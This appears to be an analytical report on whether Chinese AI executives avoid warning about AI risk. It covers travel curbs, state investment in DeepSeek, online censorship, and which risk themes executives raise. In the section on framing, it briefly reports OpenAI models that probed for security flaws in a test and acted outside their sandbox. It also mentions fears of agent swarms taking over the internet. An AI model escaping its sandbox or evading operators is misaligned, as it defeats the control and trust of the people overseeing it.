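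Meta announced on 29 December 2025 that it was buying Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion. Manus had passed $100 million in annual recurring revenue eight months after its launch. Meta planned to keep the service running and build the technology into its own products. Manus's chief executive, Xiao Hong, would report to Meta's chief operating officer.

Chinese authorities began examining whether the sale broke the rules on export controls and foreign investment. In March 2026 they reportedly barred Xiao and the company's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the foreign investment review office of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's top economic planning agency, formally prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to undo it. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) describes the announcement as brief. The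 announcement alarmed founders and investors who had hoped to use "Singapore-washing", moving a Chinese company to Singapore to escape interference from both Beijing and Washington. Meta said the deal had complied with the law.

Tencent and other earlier shareholders bought Manus back from Meta in August, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Now Finance's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* cited a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the founders' travel ban and that regulators had told Manus its business would not suffer once it separated from Meta. By 28 September Xiao was in Singapore for the launch of Manus 2.0.

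On 8 October the parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million at a valuation of $4 billion. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* reports that the restrictions on both men had ended and that the overseas headquarters remained in Singapore, although all 17 jobs the company advertised that day were in Beijing. Someone close to the deal told the newspaper that the regulators had achieved their aim and Chinese capital now dominated the shareholding. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the outcome a remarkable reversal but warned against comparing a $4 billion valuation on paper with $2 billion in cash.

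The founders' punishment was mild. They lost their freedom to travel for around half a year, and investors then valued their company at twice its earlier price. But another founder might notice that the authorities restricted the two men personally before ruling on the deal, and relaxed the restrictions as the separation from Meta went through. Someone waiting for an exit ban to end has good reason to avoid annoying the government on any subject.

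Nobody publicly accused Xiao or Ji of saying anything wrong. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing objected to Meta as the buyer, not to Manus's business, and she thought this made the case different from Ant's. Wang presents Manus as a warning to entrepreneurs who appear too independent. That reading fits a founder who moves abroad and sells to an American company, but we can infer very little from it about one who stays in Beijing and says AI might be dangerous.

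### Who may travel

The restrictions on Manus's founders came during an investigation, but other AI specialists have faced travel limits without being suspected of wrongdoing. Early in 2025 Chinese authorities told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by The Korea Times (*China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns*, 2025). GZERO Media (2025) explained that there was no formal ban and that the warnings came from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai. Officials feared that the travellers might reveal secrets, or that the United States might have them detained and use them as bargaining chips. Canada had arrested Huawei's Meng Wanzhou at America's request in 2018. The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US* adds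 that the authorities wanted returning travellers to report in detail on whom they had met.

By May 2026 the advice had become a requirement for some people. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says that some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed approval before any foreign trip. China had long restricted nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies in this way, but extending the practice to private firms was unusual. The agencies chose people for their importance to the country, regardless of rank, so a junior engineer could need approval when a more senior manager did not.

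Rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people whom officials consider a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", according to *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives also needed approval to travel abroad, even for short holidays. Bloomberg's sources said the list of those affected would gradually grow, according to 吳's *愈管愈寬！中國AI與半導體人才出境管控 傳家人短期旅遊都須上報審批* (2026).

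The September rules are public, but nearly all the rest comes from anonymous sources. Still, the reports are consistent with one another over eighteen months and describe steadily tighter control.

Some DeepSeek staff had reportedly surrendered their passports by mid-2025 because they had access to information that the authorities could classify as state secrets, Singer and Sheehan write. Such secrecy could also affect what people say about risk. An AI executive's most persuasive warnings are specific, such as that a model in testing helped with a cyberattack or evaded its operators, but they also reveal what the model can do. If those capabilities might count as a state secret, a careful executive would give the warning only to officials, even if nobody had discouraged talk of AI danger.

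Foreign travel also gives executives some of their best chances to discuss catastrophic risk, at conferences and in unofficial dialogues with American experts. The official who approves the trip can decide who takes part. An executive who embarrassed the government at one meeting might not get permission for the next one until it was too late to attend.

### Official favour at DeepSeek

In 2024 DeepSeek was a little-known startup connected to the hedge fund High-Flyer. On 20 January 2025, the day it released its R1 model, Liang joined other businesspeople and experts at a meeting with the premier, Li Qiang. Four weeks later he sat in the front row at Xi's symposium. Within months, authorities in Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, reportedly began screening investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told recruiters to stop approaching its staff.

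State money came later, and at first there was less of it than early accounts implied. In the spring of 2026, afraw wrote that the state's semiconductor fund was DeepSeek's lead investor. In June, however, reporters described a round of about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), of which Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan. The state money they identified came from a separate body, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund. Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise* reports that this fund put in around $150 million, after earlier plans that at one point had it leading the round.

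That was about 2 per cent of the money raised and about 0.3 per cent of the company at its reported valuation of roughly 330 billion yuan. The fund got better terms than the other outside investors, who put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, received no votes and agreed not to sell for five years. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* reports that the state fund invested directly, kept its voting rights and was exempt from the lock-up. Reuters could not verify the details. The arrangement resembles a golden share in that the stake is tiny and carries privileges, but the reports mention no board seat or veto, and 0.3 per cent of the votes would not let the fund overrule Liang.

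The second round brought in much more state capital. DeepSeek reportedly raised 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion, and state investors supplied 27 per cent of the money, according to 刘. Company records from November show China Mobile, China Telecom and CITIC Securities among the 31 new partners. They invested through a partnership that owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, so the state's part of the round would be a little under 5 per cent of the company. These investors have no votes either (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*). CITIC Securities is also preparing the company's stock listing.

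### Whether favour restrains as much as threat

Official favour gives a founder more to lose. Before 2025 Liang owned nearly all of DeepSeek and had taken no outside money, so he needed comparatively little from officials. By late 2026 he had state shareholders and a planned listing, and some of his staff needed permission to leave the country. C in the previous section's inequality had therefore risen. Singer and Sheehan write that this kind of official attention brings money and access to policymakers. But they think companies that were once largely free to set their own policies on frontier AI safety may now hesitate to depart from the Party's unstated norms. They don't name a company that has changed its behaviour.

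Favour can also make punishment less likely. Officials who have praised DeepSeek, bought shares in it and installed its models in government offices would damage their own interests by crippling it. China said it would protect its firms after the United States banned government agencies from using DeepSeek in October 2026, according to headlines in The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race*. Liang has also had room to bargain, since he kept control through two very large funding rounds. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reports that he told investors he would prioritise research towards AGI over short-term profit. Chan had testified that Chinese policymakers were not aiming at AGI, but Liang faced no known penalty for the statement.

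A founder the state favours can also raise a concern directly with the premier, and might lose that access by taking the concern to a newspaper. afraw describes an unspoken social contract in which the state, and the academic institutions it funds, take responsibility for the hardest questions about AI while companies build the technology. A founder who accepts this arrangement may stay quiet for reasons other than fear.

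Official favour probably restrains a founder less harshly than an explicit threat would, but it may affect more of what he says. He can try to work out what conduct a threat covers and avoid it, but almost any awkward remark could spoil the relationship that favour depends on. Some of what comes with favour is also compulsory. Liang could limit the state's votes in his company, but people whom officials value enough to put on the travel list cannot refuse to be on it.

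### No known case over AI danger

There is no publicly known case of Chinese officials using any of these levers because an executive had spoken about AI danger, and Wang cites none. The Manus order concerned a foreign sale, the CAC's reported check on DeepSeek and Moonshot concerned users' prompts, and the travel limits apply to people who have said nothing controversial.

That absence is weaker evidence of tolerance because few executives have tested it and a reprisal might go unnoticed. If the CAC took four extra months over a filing, the company might not know whether the cause was a remark, a weak test result or an overworked office. It would also have little reason to complain publicly while it waited.

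An executive also has more reason to stay silent when the company depends on several agencies. Suppose, with invented figures, that an executive would gain 2 units from giving a warning, and that an offended agency could cause a delay resulting in a loss of 30 units. If only one agency mattered and the executive saw a 2 per cent chance of offending it, the expected loss would be 0.6 and speaking would be worthwhile. With five such agencies the expected loss is 3, so the executive stays silent, although no single agency would have deterred the warning. A finance chief preparing a listing, or an investor with no vote but a lot of money at stake, may also ask the founder to avoid the subject, even if no official has mentioned it.

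This explains how the state's leverage could work without anyone using it, but not why executives would avoid discussing catastrophic risk in particular. The same agencies hold the same powers over executives who talk about chip shortages or building AGI, and executives do talk about both. The leverage gives executives a strong reason to follow official preferences once they have guessed them. Whether they have guessed that Beijing would rather they didn't discuss catastrophe depends on what they see officials delete, tolerate and repeat.

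## How commentary on AI is censored

Warnings that AI could destroy humanity circulate quite freely on the Chinese internet, but articles asking for access to foreign AI tools have disappeared. Executives can see some of what stays online, and several of their companies delete some of the censored content themselves. This may shape what executives think they can safely say, although censors hide much of their work even from researchers who study it.

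### From an order to a deleted post

Party and state agencies send Chinese media and websites secret instructions almost every day on whether and how to cover the news. Whistle-blowers have leaked hundreds of them, many to China Digital Times, a California-based site that documents Chinese censorship. One that China Digital Times (2015) published told video sites to delete *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution, and to control commentary on it. VOA (2021), an American broadcaster, quotes two milder instructions, one to shift coverage of floods towards the recovery and one about street vendors that reads "Please do not hype further". Sarah Cook of Freedom House, an American group that monitors political rights, writes that the vast majority of the 500-odd directives it analysed demanded something negative, such as deleting an article.

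Platforms must also delete some content without being ordered to. CAC rules in force since March 2020 list 11 kinds of illegal content and nine kinds of "negative" content. A platform that finds such content must act immediately, keep a record and report it to the authorities. According to *Deleted articles added to China Digital Times' 404 archive in September 2026* (2026), nothing in the rules obliges the platform to tell the author or allows the author to object. Platforms have good reason to delete when in doubt, because a platform risks trouble with its regulator if it leaves up a forbidden article and doesn't have to explain removing a permitted one.

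Software does the first round of checking. In 2016 the research group Citizen Lab found that WeChat's servers dropped chat messages that matched a list of keywords, without notifying the user. The list was longer for group chats than for conversations between two people, and some blocked words went through in later tests. *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026), by a Hong Kong democracy activist and former legislator, reports that WeChat, Weibo (a microblogging platform) and Douyin (ByteDance's Chinese version of TikTok) have since added AI models that scan text, pictures and video in real time and pass unclear cases to human reviewers. Law describes a WeChat user who joked to a colleague about immortality after a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing how long people might live. The message stayed on the user's computer but vanished from his phone and never reached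 the colleague.

These models make mistakes, partly because censorship leaves them with fewer examples to learn from. People who expect deletion avoid a subject or use coded language, which makes it harder for the models to distinguish forbidden text from permitted text. Human Rights in China (HRIC 2026) relays a report that a Tencent platform apparently blocked a Communist Youth League video celebrating the Party's anniversary for a "suspected violation of national policies and regulations".

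Platforms can also suspend whole accounts. In January 2023 Weibo announced temporary or permanent bans on 1,120 accounts after finding 12,854 violations in discussions of the government's Covid-19 policies, Firstpost reported.

### AI companies as censors

Tencent and ByteDance run some of the largest of these platforms. Their managers have to hire reviewers, train filters and answer to the CAC when they miss prohibited content. A leak from LeTV, a video platform, gives some idea of the work. HRIC reports that China Digital Times published 718 directives that LeTV received between 2017 and 2020, with detailed demands about content and reporting to the authorities. If the leak covers all four years, LeTV received about one directive every two days.

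Someone who does this work for years learns that a subject can be acceptable one week and forbidden the next, and that the company is punished for guessing wrong. A manager with that experience might be just as cautious in his own speeches. But he also knows better than most people what the authorities actually object to. In the earlier model of vague limits, an executive who could tell safe remarks from forbidden ones would speak more. A Tencent manager who sees articles about AI catastrophe pass the filters every week could therefore reasonably feel less nervous about the subject than a startup founder does. No executive is on record as having become more or less cautious for these reasons, and the head of a company as large as Tencent may never read a deletion order.

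Startups without a social platform censor their own models. According to China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall*, local governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in early 2025, and within weeks the company released an update that evaded sensitive questions more often than the original version. China Media Project thinks the rush probably led to the change. Users can sometimes see the filtering happen. For AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026), researchers asked nine models, four of them Chinese, about feminism in China, and twice saw text appear on the screen and then vanish.

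Deletion also affects the data used to train AI models. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require training data to come from lawful sources, which excludes material the authorities have censored (Global Voices, *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system*, 2025). Developers therefore need to know what the state has removed from the internet so they can keep it out of their training data.

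### Articles about AI that disappeared

Few deletions of writing about AI have been documented, and the published descriptions give little detail. Wang reports that the state censored articles urging it to allow foreign AI tools, articles asking whether China was becoming an "AI island" cut off from the rest of the world, and warnings that heavy use of AI in creative industries would lower the quality of the work. She covers all of these in one sentence, without titles, authors or dates. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* (2026) adds that censors removed posts about autonomous driving crashes after the crashes had attracted wide attention. It does not identify the crashes or the platforms that removed the posts.

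China Digital Times keeps an archive of deleted articles, which can show that a text is gone but rarely why. It added 31 articles in September 2026, 29 of them from WeChat's public accounts. The published summary doesn't describe all 31, but their known subjects include a missing woman, a knife attack, a labour dispute and new drone rules, and none of these is AI. The archive's editors believe that the great majority of the missing articles were censored and that a few authors deleted their own under pressure. WeChat also removes articles for other reasons, and in April 2026 it deleted batches of them under a rule against using AI or other automation in place of human authors, as 吳 reported. A missing article about AI may therefore have been removed as spam rather than censored for what it said.

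Most of the known cases involve a policy that officials already defend. Asking for access to foreign AI tools means asking for an exception to the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Qian explains in *How to Use Banned US Models in China* that the government has explicitly banned only ChatGPT, while the firewall blocks Claude and Gemini. American providers also restrict Chinese users. Complaining about the firewall was risky well before these tools existed. McCarthy reports in *Editor of nationalist Global Times questions Beijing's online censorship* that Hu Xijin, then the editor of the Global Times, suggested on Weibo in 2019 that people should have more access to the outside internet, and soon deleted the post. The "AI island" articles make a similar complaint about isolation. Posts about crashes raise safety concerns about an industry the government promotes.

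The warnings about creative work fit less well. They are criticisms of the technology's effects, which writers and film-makers make everywhere. But they conflict with a government plan, described by the New York Times, for AI to reach more than 70 per cent of Chinese society by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. If censors removed the warnings for that reason, they could also object to an executive who said that AI was dangerous and China should slow down. This inference is tentative because the articles' wording is unknown.

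### Lao Dongyan and surveillance

Lao Dongyan, a criminal law professor at Tsinghua University, is the best-documented case of someone the authorities silenced for criticizing a use of AI. According to Wang, she criticized facial recognition on the Beijing subway in 2019. On 29 January 2022 she wrote on Weibo that officials were using the pandemic as a pretext to control the population through technology, from facial recognition to limits on the internet. The post disappeared within 20 minutes, according to CCAS, an Indian research group.

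In May 2022 censors deleted another of her posts, this one about pandemic surveillance. Two days later she posted again and called on China's highest judicial authorities to consider the privacy risks of mass data collection, as FORUM-ASIA's *China: academic critic of COVID-19 tight surveillance censored on social media* (2022) records. That autumn, shortly before a Party congress, her Weibo account was suddenly empty. The South China Morning Post could not establish how or why, and she declined to comment.

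She was still criticising internet policy in public a year later. When Weibo began to display the real names of influential users, she warned that this could bring online abuse into their offline lives and help criminals target them, according to Global Voices' *New policy requires Chinese influencers to display their personal information on Weibo* (2023). In 2024 she opposed a plan for a national internet ID. China Media Project reports that Weibo banned her account on 7 August, after she defended her criticism. Wang adds that state media attacked her.

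Lao's posts kept disappearing for at least two and a half years before the ban, but she continued to write. She wrote throughout about what the state does with data about its citizens, so her case shows that criticizing surveillance is dangerous, even for a professor at a leading university. It is much weaker evidence about the danger of warning that AI might escape everyone's control, including the state's.

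### Campaigns against pessimism

Chinese authorities also punish people for pessimism. In 2021 they ran a two-month campaign against financial posts that they considered harmful to the economy. The Standard's *China bans negative finance writers as stock market sinks* reports that Weibo banned the well-known economist Ren Zeping in January 2022 after he called on the central bank to print money for subsidies. It also describes further bans as share prices fell in 2023. In October 2025, The New York Times reported on the punishment of "excessively pessimistic" social media users.

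Index on Censorship's *China is punishing online influencers for spreading doom and gloom* describes one target of the later campaign, a video blogger named Hu. He used "Apple" as an adjective for anything expensive and good, including people and universities, and "Android" for the inferior version. Nobody published a full explanation when his accounts were removed, but a Party committee's blog criticised vloggers who divided society into classes by the phones people used.

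Neither Ren nor Hu got into trouble for talking about AI, and people in China can discuss its effect on jobs. Wang writes that worries about job losses and scams appear in public, especially when the writer presents them as a matter of responsible governance. The media widely covered a Chinese court's ruling that a company could not lawfully fire a man on the grounds that AI had taken over his job. State media have been less sympathetic to taxi drivers who fear driverless cars, and compared their worries to those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. That ridicule is milder than deletion, but a writer who blamed unemployment on the government's AI plan might be treated more harshly, because the post would be about both the economy and a national policy.

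### Warnings about extinction

None of the deletions described above concerned human extinction or loss of control, and there is good evidence that writing on both subjects stays online. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examined 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed four Western essays about advanced AI. About 85 per cent summarised the essays without taking a side. Duff estimates that coverage of each of two essays, one of them Amodei's January 2026 essay, probably reached more than a million readers. The Paper, a state media outlet, covered both. In September 2026 the Global Times reported a warning from three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Its headline called this a "doomsday warning", in the translation given in Cowhig's *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

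Chinese editors do cut references to China. Only 43 per cent of Duff's sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, which was central to all four essays. A financial news provider published nearly all of Amodei's essay but left out the paragraph that singled out the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm's translation changed "CCP" to "large state entities". Duff thinks writers and editors probably made these cuts on their own initiative, since the originals remained freely accessible and some sources discussed China openly.

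Duff could analyse only the articles he could still find, so his sample probably omits any that a platform deleted within 20 minutes. The warnings that circulated also came from foreigners and were mostly about foreign laboratories. A Party newspaper may readily report that Anthropic's staff are frightened of what the company is building, but a Chinese chief executive who expressed the same fear about his own model would be talking about a Chinese product that Chinese regulators had approved.

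The absence of known deletions is some evidence against routine deletion, but its strength depends on how often deletions become public. If each deleted article has a chance q of reaching a public archive, and platforms delete n articles on a subject, the chance that outsiders see none of them is (1 − q)ⁿ. If q were 2 per cent, a figure invented for illustration, there would be about a two in three chance that outsiders saw none of 20 deleted articles about extinction, but less than a 2 per cent chance that they saw none of 200. Routine deletion on a large scale would therefore probably have left some trace, but occasional deletion might not. Messages that a filter blocks before anyone reads them leave no dead link to archive, and Cook warned in her 2017 review that leaks of directives were becoming rarer.

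Hidden deletions also do little to frighten executives. A founder who doesn't know that an article about extinction was deleted can't take it as a warning, though he may know if his own company runs the platform that deleted it.

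## Which AI risks executives raise and which they avoid

Chinese executives talk more openly about some dangers of AI than others. They discuss lost jobs and cyberattacks on stage. The head of Alibaba has boasted of models that improve themselves, a capability Dario Amodei gives as a reason to slow down. Officials attack some of these themes and raise others themselves.

Executives may leave a theme unsaid because they are afraid, uninterested or busy, so their silence alone doesn't show that it is off-limits. Calling it off-limits requires a record of punishment, deletion or a hostile official line.

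In the table, "said openly" means that a company's head or chosen representative raised the theme without visible repercussions. "Official terms" means that the speaker framed it using a phrase or policy that officials already use. "Not found" is weak evidence that executives have been silent, since founders speak at many Chinese events that foreign reporters never cover. "Unsettled" marks themes with too little evidence about executives to classify.

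| Theme | What executives say | Dated example | Documented barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and cyber security | said openly | Hu Zhenquan, president of 360 Digital Security, November 2025 | none known |
| Job loss | said openly | Chen Deli, for DeepSeek, November 2025 | none known for the theme as a whole |
| Misbehaving agents | official terms | Fu Hongyu, of Alibaba's research institute, July 2026 | none known |
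| Recursive self-improvement | said openly as an achievement, not found as a warning | Eddie Wu, head of Alibaba, September 2026 | none known |
| Loss of control | not found as a plain warning | nearest is Chen on human safety, November 2025 | none known |
| Slowing development | support not found | Eric Xu of Huawei argued for speeding up, September 2026 | hostile official line |
| Surveillance and state misuse | not found | none | deletions and a ban, in Lao Dongyan's case |
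| Criticism of regulators | unsettled for AI | Jack Ma on finance, October 2020 | the halted Ant listing |
| Fraud and deepfakes | unsettled | none | none known |
| Misuse for weapons | unsettled | none | none known |
| Military AI | unsettled | none | unclear |

Chen and Fu are employees who spoke for their companies. Their remarks show what a company will let an employee say in public, which may be more or less than its chief executive would say.

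Executives should find deepfakes and biological weapons fairly easy to discuss. China already bans the use of deepfakes to spread disinformation, according to La Opinión's *Cuál es la visión de China sobre los peligros* (2026), and experts working under the CAC's guidance have written about terrorists and biological weapons. Military AI seems harder for executives to discuss. In his second letter, Ro Khanna accused the companies of supporting China's military, so anything an executive said on the subject could help someone in Washington argue for sanctions.

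### Chen Deli at Wuzhen

Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, gave the best-documented warning from a leading Chinese developer. He spoke on 7 November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which the government organises in Wuzhen, on a panel of six Hangzhou technology companies nicknamed the "six little dragons". Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that the other five companies sent their founders, while DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sent Chen. DeepSeek's representatives had made no public appearance since the company became famous that January, apart from Liang's televised meeting with Xi in February, according to the Reuters report in RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025).

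Chen was asked about DeepSeek's success and how its open-source approach would help AI to progress. He answered by predicting how AI would affect work and society over the next 20 years. He said people and AI would enjoy a "honeymoon" for the next three to five years, during which technology companies should act as evangelists. In five to ten years AI would begin to replace some workers, and companies should become whistle-blowers who tell the public which jobs and skills are at risk. In ten to twenty years AI might take over most work and destabilise society. Companies would then have to be guardians, or "defenders" in Reuters' translation, who keep people safe and help to rebuild the social order.

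He denied that this was alarmist. He argued that earlier inventions were tools directed by human intelligence, but AI could become an independent intelligence and might surpass ours, so it might destroy jobs without creating enough new ones. He told the audience he was "extremely positive about the technology" but took a negative view of its likely effect on society.

Most of Chen's warning concerns jobs. He also spoke of keeping people safe, but the published accounts don't record what he wanted to protect them from. MGR Online's *DeepSeek" เตือนจับตา ‘หายนะตกงาน’ จากยุค AGI*, a Thai summary of a South China Morning Post report, adds that he pointed to the dangers of competing to build superintelligence. This is a single second-hand line, and it does not appear in the fuller English accounts. Chen warned seriously about social upheaval and mentioned loss of control at most in passing.

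### Party line or candour

Gizmodo's *‘I View the Impact It Could Have on Society Negatively.’* dismissed similar warnings from American billionaires as probable hype but said Chen's sounded "more like the literal party line". It cited China's heavy regulation of technology and Xi's call, a little over a week earlier, for a global body to govern AI. The setting supports this reading, since DeepSeek was already a national symbol and would probably have thought carefully about what its founder's stand-in should say at a government conference.

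Chen's point was that the new jobs created by technology might not be enough, but Liu Qiangdong, chairman of the online retailer JD.com, discussed automation in a safer way at the opening ceremony that same day. He said that the company's new sorting centre in Beijing had replaced 90 per cent of its former workforce with robots, according to Xinhua's *Chinese tech leaders spotlight AI future at World Internet Conference* (2025). He presented this as progress, and China Daily's *Summit urges joint efforts in shared digital future* (2025) reports his promise that robots would free people from heavy, repetitive work and that technology would create large numbers of new jobs.

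The report by Xinhua, the state news agency, also suggests that Chen had strayed slightly from the official line. It repeated his warning about jobs and his call for companies to guard humanity, then said he remained optimistic because new jobs would emerge, productivity would rise and humanity would keep "its unshakable role as the center of wisdom". In Geopolitechs' account, he argued nearly the opposite. Chen may have said both things in a long discussion. If he didn't, Xinhua made his remarks more optimistic, which it wouldn't have needed to do if he had simply repeated the Party's view.

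In *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse*, Thorbecke (2025) thought DeepSeek's warning deserved attention, especially if it touched on "a topic Beijing has spent years trying to bury". That description seems too strong for job losses in general. Xinhua distributed the warning, although its English service is aimed at foreigners, and the domestic press also discusses the subject.

afraw counts job replacement and inequality among the questions that companies leave to the state and academics. Chen also departed from expectations here by wanting companies to warn the public about job losses and later to help reshape society. That would give private firms part of a task the Party regards as its own.

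Chen was probably being candid about a theme that was already fairly safe politically. A speaker can believe something and also know that officials will tolerate it, so Gizmodo's reading conflicts less than it seems to with the view that Chen was candid.

DeepSeek suffered no visible harm from Chen's remarks, and state investors bought into the company the following year, though this does not show how anyone treated Chen himself. At the next Wuzhen summit, on 3 November 2026, DeepSeek engineer Gao Xi joined a panel on open-source AI. 世界新聞網's *AI開源助攻AGI發展？* (2026) reports that he called time the company's real competitor and urged developers to race towards AGI. Gao sounded very unlike Chen, but they were different people discussing different subjects, so we can't infer that DeepSeek had withdrawn Chen's warning.

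### Superintelligence as a business plan

Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has gone further than Chen in his predictions about AI. At the company's annual cloud conference on 22 September 2026, he said that machines did less than 3 per cent as much "thinking" as humanity but would eventually do more than 1,000 times as much, according to Khaleej Times' *Alibaba deepens AI push with new chip, bigger model; shares jump 5%* (2026). Mint's *Alibaba launches new AI chip, CEO Eddie Wu calls it ‘most powerful’* (2026) quotes his equivalent forecast that machines would end up doing 99.9 per cent of all thinking.

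Wu said that Alibaba was pursuing superintelligence and had made progress on recursive self-improvement. Alibaba (2026) describes a month of fully automated runs in which its Qwen3.8-Max model went through 33 cycles of designing a training process, checking data, running experiments and diagnosing errors. The company says this raised the model's score from 40 to 45 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests of ability. In a separate experiment, the model worked on a chip design for more than 60 hours and reduced the chip's area by 42 per cent.

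Eight days earlier, an official standards body had warned about the same tendency in AI. Its updated safety framework, quoted in The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*, called for vigilance in case the technology's speed and direction exceeded human control. Wu could have urged caution in the government's own language, but neither Khaleej Times nor Mint reports that he did.

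Commercial interest explains this better than fear of the subject, which Wu raised himself. He was promoting chips and cloud services to customers and investors, and Alibaba's Hong Kong shares rose 5.1 per cent that day. His speech also coincided with the deadline for Khanna's first request. When Khanna asked about self-improving systems in a second letter, Alibaba had already answered the question publicly.

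Alibaba kept its place at official events after the forecast. Six weeks later its chairman, Joe Tsai, spoke at the opening of the Wuzhen summit. 聯合新聞網's *李強烏鎮峰會提AI治理提倡議* (2026) reports that at the same ceremony the premier, Li Qiang, said AI should not replace people entirely and that people must remain in charge. His position is hard to reconcile with a future in which machines do 99.9 per cent of the thinking, but nobody seems to have required Alibaba to explain the conflict.

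Founders also say things that might embarrass Beijing. At an event in January 2026, two days after Zhipu's shares began trading, its founder Tang Jie said that China's gap with the United States "may actually be widening". Bloomberg's *China AI Leaders Warn of Widening Gap With US* reports that Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, saw less than a 20 per cent chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic through a fundamental breakthrough within three to five years. The speakers blamed limited resources and American export controls. Their pessimism therefore also supported the case for giving Chinese laboratories more chips and money, whereas a warning about catastrophe might support giving them less freedom.

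Talk of AGI also varies with the audience. The founders of DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have all said publicly that they are building it. When afraw and other visitors asked researchers about their goals, the researchers said more modestly that they wanted AI to replace them. afraw calls this "the wisdom of what not to say" in front of Westerners who might write it down. The researchers may have been cautious for that reason, or they may have found grand talk about the future embarrassing, as many engineers do.

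### What officials have attacked

Of the AI risk themes, state media are most clearly hostile to slowing AI development. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's essay, the state-owned China Daily called the American proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve dominance. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) accused the executives of an ulterior motive. 联合早报's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* reports that Global Times had already described the idea as a "Cold War script". A Chinese chief executive who endorsed a slowdown that week would have been siding with people the state press was attacking by name.

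He would also have been endorsing measures against his own company. Amodei wanted to ban sales of advanced chips to China, crack down on distillation and stop Chinese developers from using overseas data centres remotely. He thought these measures could greatly widen the American lead within three to five years. Any Chinese laboratory would reject those terms even without censorship. It is unknown whether officials would attack an executive who proposed a slowdown without them.

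Critics mostly attacked the motives and the remedy, and left the danger itself open to discussion. On 13 September, 财联社's *Anthropic掌门人呼吁放缓模型迭代 马斯克、奥尔特曼齐响应* (2026), a mainland financial news report, relayed Amodei's fear that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. Three days later, the columnist 佘宗明 argued in DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳* that the American executives' worries were well founded, but doubted that Amodei was fit to lead the response. According to 香港01's *Anthropic聯手OpenAI呼籲放慢AI發展？*, Zhu Youping, a researcher at China's State Information Center, saw "real safety anxiety" mixed with commercial calculation.

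Loss of control does not appear to be off-limits to executives, even though they don't raise it. Officials name the danger, columnists call the fear reasonable, and platforms don't remove discussion of it. But an executive might worry that warning about his own product would sound like support for a slowdown, so hostility to a slowdown could also discourage warnings it doesn't directly target.

Surveillance is more strictly off-limits, because the authorities have acted against people inside China over it. Lao Dongyan had posts removed and eventually lost her account. Wang adds that police in Shanghai were seen questioning a man who had dressed as a surveillance camera for a Halloween parade in November 2023. Neither case involved a businessperson, but the head of an AI company has little reason to expect gentler treatment and may also have public-sector customers to consider.

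The evidence on public criticism of regulators comes from finance, where Ma mocked his regulators and lost a listing. AI companies that objected privately to the CAC's draft rules in 2023 won changes. These examples suggest that the limit is on how executives criticize regulators, but they don't show what would happen to an executive who publicly called the CAC's AI rules inadequate.

### How framing makes a theme safer

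Executives can make a topic safer to discuss by changing whom they blame and what they ask for. In July 2026, Fu Hongyu, who heads the AI governance centre at Alibaba's research institute, spoke to reporters about OpenAI models that had searched for security flaws during a test and acted outside their sandbox. He said the incident showed an imbalance between cyberattack and defence, according to National Business Daily's *阿里研究院人工智能治理中心主任傅宏宇* (2026). He proposed strengthening defences, partly with Chinese open-source models. He also credited China with "agile governance", in which regulators set red lines and standards bodies quickly adopt good industry practice. He compared governance to fastening a seat belt in a speeding car.

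Fu described AI that had escaped its limits, which is close to loss of control. But the AI was American, and the remedy was Chinese and did not require anyone to slow AI development. The same remarks about Alibaba's own agents would have been a much harder test of what the company and its regulators would accept.

Security companies can talk about danger even more easily, because they sell protection from it. Hu Zhenquan of 360 Digital Security told a Wuzhen forum in 2025 that AI's power to imitate and generate almost anything was also its weakness, and proposed using AI to protect AI systems, according to People's Daily Online's *Governance, tech key to healthy AI* (2025). A year later, the security company Qi An Xin warned that advanced models could find and weaponise software flaws in hours instead of months, as The Standard's *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid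 tech breakthroughs* (2026) reports. These warnings may be accurate, but they do the companies no harm and may win them customers.

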